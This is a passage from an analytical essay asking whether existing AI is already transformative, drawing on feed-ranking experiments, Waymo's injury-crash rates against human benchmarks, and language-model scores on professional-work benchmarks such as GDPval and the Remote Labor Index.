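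The accounts people followed probably explain much of the difference. The algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts. A removal test measures the effect of continuing to use a system, which can be close to zero even when starting to use it had a real effect.

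This explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who want more control over what they see might also react differently to an algorithm. The comparison that found the effect included only about 1,200 people, and the effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

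A feed can affect how people feel about the opposing party if someone designs it to. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

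Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the rise in partisan animosity in America. The national trend is slow, at about 0.7 degrees a year, which is the main reason the comparison sounds large. Both margins of error come close to including zero. More strikingly, about three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers could not detect any change in how much people used it. So people can fail to notice a change in ranking even when it affects how they feel.

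### When everyone's feed changes

These experiments change the feeds of only some individuals. A participant with a chronological feed still talks to friends who use the algorithm, reads journalists who write to suit it and votes for politicians who campaign through it. The comparison group does too, so any effect the algorithm has on both groups through other people cancels out when researchers compare them.

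Suppose a change to one person's feed shifts that person's opinion by d, and people also move by a fraction c of the average shift among those around them. If everyone's feed changes, the average shift s satisfies s = d + cs, so s = d/(1 − c). If d is 2 degrees, s is 4 degrees when c is 0.5 and 20 degrees when c is 0.9. An experiment on scattered individuals measures d but not c. The fraction c could also be negative, if people react against the opinions around them, and then the collective effect would be smaller than the individual one.

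Facebook's emergency measures are a rare case of a company changing nearly everyone's feed at once. The 24% fall that Bagchi and colleagues found suggests that such a change can greatly affect what a whole country reads. But there was no comparison group, the election might have changed the news people shared, and the figure covers what people saw but not what they believed. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

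Creators also respond to algorithms. If a platform starts to reward replies, people who depend on it for an audience will learn to write posts that provoke replies. A test on a small share of readers gives these writers almost no reason to change what they make, so both groups of readers choose from whatever the writers have already produced.

Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is indirect evidence that writers who want to reach more people on X have a reason to discuss politics, though not clearly a reason to be more hostile about it. News organisations have a different problem if the algorithm shows their posts less than half as often as a chronological feed would.

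On Netflix, the updates moved viewing away from the top 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half. Aridor and colleagues conclude that improving algorithms should make moderately popular titles a better investment, and cite research showing that medium-budget films have become sustainable to produce. Cheaper distribution could also explain that trend. Sixty days is also too short for a studio to notice a shift in its audience and make a different film.

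The experiments also reveal little about effects over years, since the longest lasted three months. Effects could build up. The X experiment found changes in opinions on current issues but not in party identity, and its researchers suggest in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. Effects could also fade. People who saw more hostile posts in Piccardi and colleagues' study reported more anger and sadness while using the feed, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference.

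Deactivation studies pay people to leave a platform altogether, so participants lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 study. In 2020, leaving it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But these studies compare using the platform with whatever people do instead, such as watching television or using another app, while everyone else stays on the platform.

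A better test would change the feeds of whole towns or countries chosen at random and follow both the audience and the creators for several years. A platform could do this far more easily than outsiders. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knows it is being studied, since platforms do not have to register such changes. The researchers hope that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, if enforced, will allow more independent audits.

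### Is this unrecognised transformative AI?

Recommendation algorithms meet some of the conditions people have in mind when they say transformative AI is already here. Billions of people use them, many without thinking of them as AI, and at least one major feed runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot. But they only predict how a person will respond to existing posts or programmes and put the most promising first. They cannot do most jobs or research, so they don't come close to meeting Karnofsky's work or science conditions.

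The measured effects on individuals are also mostly modest. Without personal recommendations, Netflix subscribers would probably watch on somewhat fewer days, and an X user's views on current events may shift a little. These effects deserve attention, but they are much smaller than the effect of gaining electricity.

People who believe the collective effects are large can accept all of these results and still argue that they don't settle the question. A recommendation algorithm can push millions of people in the same direction at once, so small effects add up instead of averaging out. If a fifth of voters use a platform and its algorithm moves 5% of them from one candidate to the other, only 1% of all voters have changed their minds, but the margin between the candidates has moved by two percentage points, enough to decide a close election. The total could be larger if people also influence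 each other. After ten years of this, everyone in an experiment's comparison group has already lived through the change that the experiment was supposed to detect.

This is a good argument against treating a null result as proof that feeds are harmless, but the voters in the example are hypothetical. Gauthier and colleagues found shifts of about 5 points in some opinions and no shift in party identification, and they did not measure votes. Growth figures can't resolve the question either, because national accounts record little of the value of free services. Large collective effects are plausible, but the evidence for them so far is mostly indirect.

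Even if these collective effects are real, it is less clear that AI causes them. A platform could rank posts by counting replies, without machine learning, and it would also reward people for starting arguments. In the example with three posts, the insult reached the top because of the weight on replies. Some of the collective effect may therefore come from the size of the platforms and from what their owners choose to reward, just as the harm of Robodebt came from the government's power to demand money. AI more clearly adds personalisation. On Netflix, at least, the current system seems to spread viewing over more titles than a popularity list would.

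The most defensible version of the claim is that recommendation algorithms have been narrowly transformative in news and entertainment. To count as narrowly transformative, they must have caused a practically irreversible change, but Facebook's 63 emergency measures show that a company can alter a feed quickly when it wants to. Some employees say Meta later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth, so the company may lack the will to keep such changes even though it has the knowledge and resources. Changes in what creators produce would be harder to undo. For example, a local newspaper that closed because feeds had stopped showing its articles would not reopen when the ranking changed back.

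## Automated driving and capability measured in service

Driving is the clearest case of a human skill that researchers can test in a working product, because crashes are easier to measure than the collective effects of a news feed. Police records show how often human drivers crash, and since 2021 American companies have had to report their automated cars' crashes to the federal government. Researchers can compare the two crash rates per mile driven.

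One participant in the 2021 forum discussion knew of no commercial robot that used deep learning, but thought a self-driving car would need it. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had already opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

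### Levels of automation and the operating domain

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. A Level 3 car can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and intervene on request. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions and needs no human supervision. Waymo's cars are at this level. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, in all conditions. None exists yet, so LeCun was right about this in his reply to Musk.

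A Level 4 car can drive itself within its operating domain, which is the range of roads, weather, speeds and places its developer designed it for. A car that drives excellently inside its domain can be useless outside it, so the claim "this car can drive itself" is incomplete unless the domain is specified.

The range of roads Waymo serves has both grown and shrunk. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed part of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*,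 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California order changed where the cars could go but not what the software could do, so an operating domain depends on regulators as well as engineers.

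### How to compare crash rates

Comparing automated driving with human driving starts with counting crashes, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a crash. Until it changed its rules in 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made companies report even minor contact that a human driver would rarely report to the police. The property damage thresholds for company and police reports are now closer, but companies are still more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Researchers therefore compare outcomes that both company and police records capture reasonably well, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

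By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's figures imply about 183 crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car and regardless of fault, or 0.67 per million miles.

A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate used for comparison should also count vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

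Waymo then makes three adjustments to the human rate:

- Road type: it counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, excluding freeways.
- Place: it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. On its figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.
- Under-reporting: NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 restores the missing ones.

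The adjusted human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate is 1 − 0.67/3.77, or about 82%, lower.

Some of the difference could be due to chance. For rare, independent events, an approximate 95% interval is the count plus or minus twice its square root. The square root of 183 is about 13.5, which gives a range of 156 to 210 crashes and a reduction of roughly 80% to 85%. Waymo uses a more exact method based on the same model of chance. Both methods account only for chance in the number of Waymo crashes, not for possible error in the human benchmark.

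Without the correction for under-reporting, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Leaving out San Francisco instead would lower the reduction to about 73%, because the city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Reasonable researchers could make these choices differently, which would change the size of Waymo's advantage but not eliminate it.

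### Results by severity and an independent check

Waymo's June 2026 figures for all five areas are as follows.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

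The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Because there were so few crashes, the interval for the true reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%.

The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. This makes sense, since software can avoid running a red light but can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it.

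Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The largest, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. It also found the greatest improvement at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The 2026 paper compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often. The paper's findings on intersections and single-vehicle crashes are consistent with Waymo's.

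The best independent check comes from IIHS. Its researchers took the crash reports that all companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for those with injuries.

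The weakest part of this method is judging which crashes a person would have reported. But even if the count missed half of the Waymo crashes that belonged in it, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% below the human rate. People also fail to report many crashes that they should, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other. Still, I trust the overall result more than the figure for any one city.

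### Which human drivers?

Waymo chose its own benchmark, the average human driver, and critics think it is too easy. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, often in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that a comparison with such drivers mostly shows the benefits of automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary new cars have. It also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that a company's safety figures can serve as public relations and distract from unusual failures and traffic jams.

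The evidence only weakly supports the point about braking. According to Waymo, emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car hits the one in front, but those are only about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's largest gains are at intersections. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims across 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

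The point about bad drivers is harder to answer, because calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive people requires knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody records this. Waymo's data therefore show that its cars are safer than the existing mix of drivers, which is the right comparison for someone who wants fewer injuries on the roads, but they don't show that the cars are safer than a good driver.

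For a passenger, the best substitute for a robotaxi is usually a taxi or an Uber. Professional drivers might be safer than average because of their experience, or more dangerous because of their long hours. Waymo says no public source reports these drivers' crashes and mileage in enough detail to tell.

Other robotaxi companies are harder to judge. They must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its mileage. California publishes miles for passenger services, but there can be too few to judge a company by. Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*, a tracker of the state's data, shows about 76,000 miles for Amazon's Zoox in June 2026. At that pace, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have about one crash worth reporting to the police every three months.

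### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough. Suppose human drivers cause r deaths per mile and a fleet drives n miles without a death. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as the human drivers, the probability of this clean record would be e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse, we need this probability to be 5% or less:

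n = −ln(0.05) / r

The American traffic death rate in 2013 was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, an automated fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, or about 3.9 million a week, so it has presumably passed 275 million by now. But the mileage doesn't settle how its death rate compares with the national rate, which includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo also counts deaths in its category for serious injuries, so the published totals don't show whether any crashes were fatal.

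Showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers is much easier than showing that it is slightly better. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. That would take about 25 years at 3.9 million miles a week. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that a fleet needs fewer miles when the events are more frequent or the difference is larger. This is why the evidence is already strong for injuries but not for deaths.

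Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulator and from one city.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

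A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. In 2025 federal regulators began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December, after several incidents in which its cars passed buses with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they won't appear in an injury rate either.

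Human drivers also pass school buses and ignore road closures, and we can't say who does it more often without rates for both. But a fault in a fleet's software can appear in thousands of cars on the same day, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people near one car. A good update can also correct the whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers. But Waymo's updates haven't always worked. According to the California regulator, the freeway incidents in November came after the company had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

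The reduction in injuries still stands, but a fleet that is much safer than human drivers on average can make mistakes that most people would find alarming.

### Remote assistance

Companies such as Presto have claimed that work done by people was automated, so it is reasonable to ask how much human help a driverless car receives. When a Waymo car encounters an unusual situation, it can contact a worker for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says an outside audit found that this arrangement follows industry practice and that the cars are autonomous.

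Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in California where Waymo's cars received remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. Over 33.3 million miles, that is about one stop every 206 miles, or four per 100 rides. The count may overstate how much the cars depend on help, because Waymo, in a filing with the state's regulator, distinguishes help given during a stop from help the car needed to continue.

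These cars don't meet a strict reading of Karnofsky's work condition, which requires AI to do the job unaided, but people probably do very little of the driving work. If each stop takes a worker five minutes and the cars average 15 mph, workers spent about 13,500 hours on a quarter's driving, or 0.6% of the 2.2 million hours human drivers would have needed. Both assumptions are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and recover the cars, but it would still be strange to say that such a service hadn't automated driving.

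The average is also misleading because many cars can need help at once. When a blackout knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested a confirmation check that the workers fell behind. Cars stopped in the road and in a few cases obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A service that needs little help on a normal day may therefore depend on people in an emergency, when help is hardest to provide.

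Regulators used to know less about such failures. According to an earlier California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) document, companies did not then have to submit details of incidents in which a car stopped and stayed where it was without a collision.

### Tesla and the supervised driver

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that requires a person to watch the road throughout. It also runs a robotaxi service, which it launched in Austin in 2025 with an employee monitoring from inside the car. Tesla later launched the Cybercab there, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

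Tesla claims that its technology is safer than human drivers. Even if cars using the supervised system crash less often, this wouldn't show that the software can drive safely alone. If the software made one mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash unless the driver intervened, and the driver caught 99 out of 100 of them, the car would crash once every million miles. That is about a quarter of the human rate IIHS used, 4.06 crashes per million miles. Without the driver, the same software would crash 100 times every million miles, about 25 times the human rate.

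The bias can also go the other way. Watching a car drive itself is boring, and IIHS warns that drivers lose focus and trust such systems too much. A supervised car might then crash more often than either the software or the person would alone. Either way, the crash rate reflects the software and the driver together, and only a service with nobody ready to take over can show how the software performs alone. Measuring this for Tesla's driverless service would require a public count of its driverless miles along with its crashes.

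### Rides, empty miles and the share of American driving

Waymo's service has grown quickly. Its cars passed their first million miles without a human driver in January 2023 (Waymo, *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, 2023), and they now cover that distance in less than two days. Weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The company added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and had reached 15 metropolitan areas by November.

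Companies in California have to report trips and miles to the CPUC every quarter, and although they withhold many details, the monthly totals are public. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but the company had previously grown much faster. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* found that rides grew by an average of 15% a month from August 2023 to December 2025, a rate that would multiply them more than fivefold in a year.

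The roads Waymo used seem to have affected its growth. Weekly rides fell in May and June 2026, when it wasn't using freeways, and recovered in September after it returned to them. Hubbard thinks the freeway pause may explain the dip, but this can't be confirmed from the data.

Abdelhalim analysed 86.3 million Waymo miles and found a passenger on board for only about 54% of them. In the third quarter of 2026, the share was about 52%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have had more cars than it needed, or that cars were preparing for service in new areas. Estimates for human-driven ride-hailing are similar, with more than 40% of miles driven without a paying passenger.

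Empty miles also change the safety comparison. A private car covers one mile for each mile its driver travels, while a robotaxi with 52% of its miles occupied covers about 1.9 for each passenger mile. If empty and occupied miles are equally risky, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.3 per million occupied miles, which is about 66% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. The advantage over an Uber would be closer to 82%, because Ubers also drive empty much of the time.

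China also has driverless taxis, from companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu said its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about half of what Waymo reported a few months later. Chinese services therefore matter for any estimate of how far the technology has spread, but we can't tell from ride counts how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers in China.

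Even Waymo accounts for a tiny share of American driving. At 3.9 million miles a week, its cars would drive about 203 million miles a year, which is 0.006% of the national total of 3.2 trillion, or about one mile in 16,000. If only half of those miles carry a passenger, as in California, its robotaxis provide a ride for about one mile in 30,000. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* noted, with data up to September 2025, that robotaxis accounted for only a fraction of the state's taxi trips.

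The removal test leads to a similar conclusion. If every Waymo car disappeared tomorrow, most of Waymo's passengers would call an Uber, take a bus or drive themselves. They might be somewhat more likely to get hurt, and some would miss the privacy, but the country's roads, suburbs and jobs would look the same. Passengers can also see that the driver's seat is empty, so the technology isn't hidden. A capability can therefore be in a product, visible to its users and better than the human average within its domain, without having changed how a country travels.

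A lot could still slow the spread of automated driving. The cities in Waymo's safety data have little snow, its cars aren't currently allowed on California's freeways, and the company, which serves 15 metropolitan areas, has not shown that it can make money in a small town. Someone who thinks the transition is certain could reply that the hard part is over, and that the rest is a matter of building cars and getting permits. If Waymo's miles doubled every year, they would reach a tenth of American driving in about 11 years, and if they grew 50% a year, it would take about 18.

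## Language-model products measured against paid work and research

Karnofsky's work condition requires AI to do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people. A robotaxi does only one job. Among widely used products, only those built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do anything close to that range of tasks. They are also the most likely to meet the science condition, because they can read papers, write code and run experiments on a computer.

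### Adding up paid work by wages

In principle, the work condition is simple to test. A tester lists the tasks that employers pay for and weights each one by its share of all wages. The tester then finds out which tasks the product can complete without help, as reliably as the people who do them now and for about the same money, and adds up the weights:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each w is a task's share of wages, and each a is 1 if the product passes that task and 0 if it doesn't. The product meets the condition if S is more than 0.5.

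Suppose a clinic spends 50% of its wages on treating patients, 30% on letters and records, and 20% on billing. A program scores 0.2 if it does all the billing without help and drafts letters that a doctor then corrects. The drafts may save the doctors hours every week, but they don't raise the score because a person still has to finish them.

Nobody has run this test on a representative sample of the world's work, but research from the pandemic gives a rough ceiling for AI that can act only through a computer. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what each occupation involves to estimate which jobs people could do entirely from home. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day. That left 37% of American jobs, which accounted for 46% of wages. AI that could do all of those jobs and no others would cover less than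 half of American work, whether measured by jobs or by wages.

For wages the shortfall is only four points, so it matters that the ceiling isn't exact. Counting tasks instead of whole jobs would raise it, since a nurse, for example, can't work from home but spends part of the day on records. Some remote jobs depend on a licence, legal responsibility or a client's trust in a particular person, which would lower it. The figures are also American, while Karnofsky's condition concerns the whole world, where more of the work is manual. Dingel and Neiman warn in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?* that their shares don't translate directly into output, partly because jobs that can be done at home may depend on jobs that can't.

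Robots could increase the share of work that AI can do, but they currently cost too much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. It also estimates that about 80% of all job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. Yet robots are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3% of tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Without the words "at about human cost", the work condition could seem nearly met because of the 80% figure.

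### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the broadest sample of office work so far. It covers 44 occupations with combined wages of $3 trillion a year. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, described in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards.

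For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess, because Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name. They agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the results depend a good deal on individual taste.

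In the first round, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI produced both the test and these figures, but the method is sound and a competitor's model scores nearly as well.

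The score tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its newer flagship model, don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ran GDPval tasks on Astra and found that it took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But according to Brand and Burnham, the company's version of the test compares models only with one another, so it can't show how often the newest models match a professional.

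GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work hard. The model receives a complete description of each task, has one attempt and cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on knowledge nobody has written down. Models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

### Whole freelance projects

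In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. They bought past work from experienced freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, and ended up with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each came with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The AI received the brief and the files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

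When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, Opus 4.8 automated 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 automated 6.3%. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 38 of the 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of such work, its margin of error would be between four and five percentage points either way.

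Some of the improvement comes from the test conditions. The first models had an hour and up to $30 for each project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a graphics chip when they needed one, and a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved. This setup is a fair way to measure capability, but a subscriber who types a request into a chatbot shouldn't expect the same result.

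Failures at launch were often basic. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, and some projects failed for more than one reason. Newer models can fail in ways that are easier to miss. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but an evaluator had to open the 3D file to see that the model was crude and had no surface textures. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI evaluate the projects instead of people, the AI passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed.

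Failed attempts also count towards the cost. Suppose a client lets AI try first and hires a person whenever the result is unacceptable. If p is the chance of success, H the person's fee, c the cost of running the AI and v the cost of checking its work, the client pays c + v + (1 − p)H on average. This is less than H only if

c + v < pH

The freelance projects cost about $600 on average. At Fable 5's success rate, a client would save money only if running the AI and checking its work together cost less than 0.158 × $600, or about $95 per project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, a limit set so that most projects would finish without reaching it. The typical cost was therefore lower, but a client would also need someone able to spot errors such as a fake bathroom. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

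The calculation gives a very different result for GDPval. At $50 an hour, a seven-hour task costs $350. If the AI's work is acceptable 85% of the time, running the AI and checking its work could cost almost $300 per task before the client lost money. An hour of careful checking would cost $50. An office can therefore reasonably try AI first on nearly everything, even though the AI doesn't meet the work condition and people still check and repair what it produces.

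### Why the results differ so much

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor in which models work with realistic office files.

| Test | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Information the AI receives | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Only what it needs | 74% |
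| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | Much more than it needs | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly visual, such as design and video | 29 hours | Only what it needs | 4% |

The Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This suggests that the low score isn't explained simply by a project being a chain of tasks, each of which a model might fail. If a project has ten parts and a model has an 85% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. This is close to Fable 5's score, but the match is probably a coincidence, because longer projects presumably have more parts and success should therefore fall with length.

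The kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes a person. Evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results, so the freelance projects lean towards 3D models, animation and sound, which language models handle less well than text. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

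Irrelevant files may also make tasks harder for AI. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three, but the AI has to find the relevant documents among files about other clients and half-finished projects. But the experts who wrote these tasks revised them to make them harder for models, so the 30% result probably understates how well models would do ordinary bank work.

A model can get most of a project right and still fail it. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4% of the available credit but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found a similar gap when they tested models on the work of their own organisation, the research group Epoch AI. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee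 would have to meet, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

The result on "every task" is less bad than it sounds, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks leaves only the ones that AI can't yet do. The example also suggests that steady progress in a model could suddenly change who does the work. A chart that is 65% right saves an employee only some time, but the employee can hand over the job entirely once the charts are reliably acceptable.

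### Reliability and time horizons

Multiplying these scores by Dingel and Neiman's share of wages gives unreliable estimates of how much paid work AI could do. If GPT-5.5 could do 84.9% of the work that Americans can do from home, it would cover 39% of wages (0.46 × 0.849). With Fable 5's 15.8%, the figure would be 7%. These estimates are far apart, and both treat an average score as a share of tasks. Suppose one model always succeeds on 85% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds 85% of the time on every task. Both score 85%, but if employers expect 95% reliability, the first model passes on 85% of tasks and the second on none.

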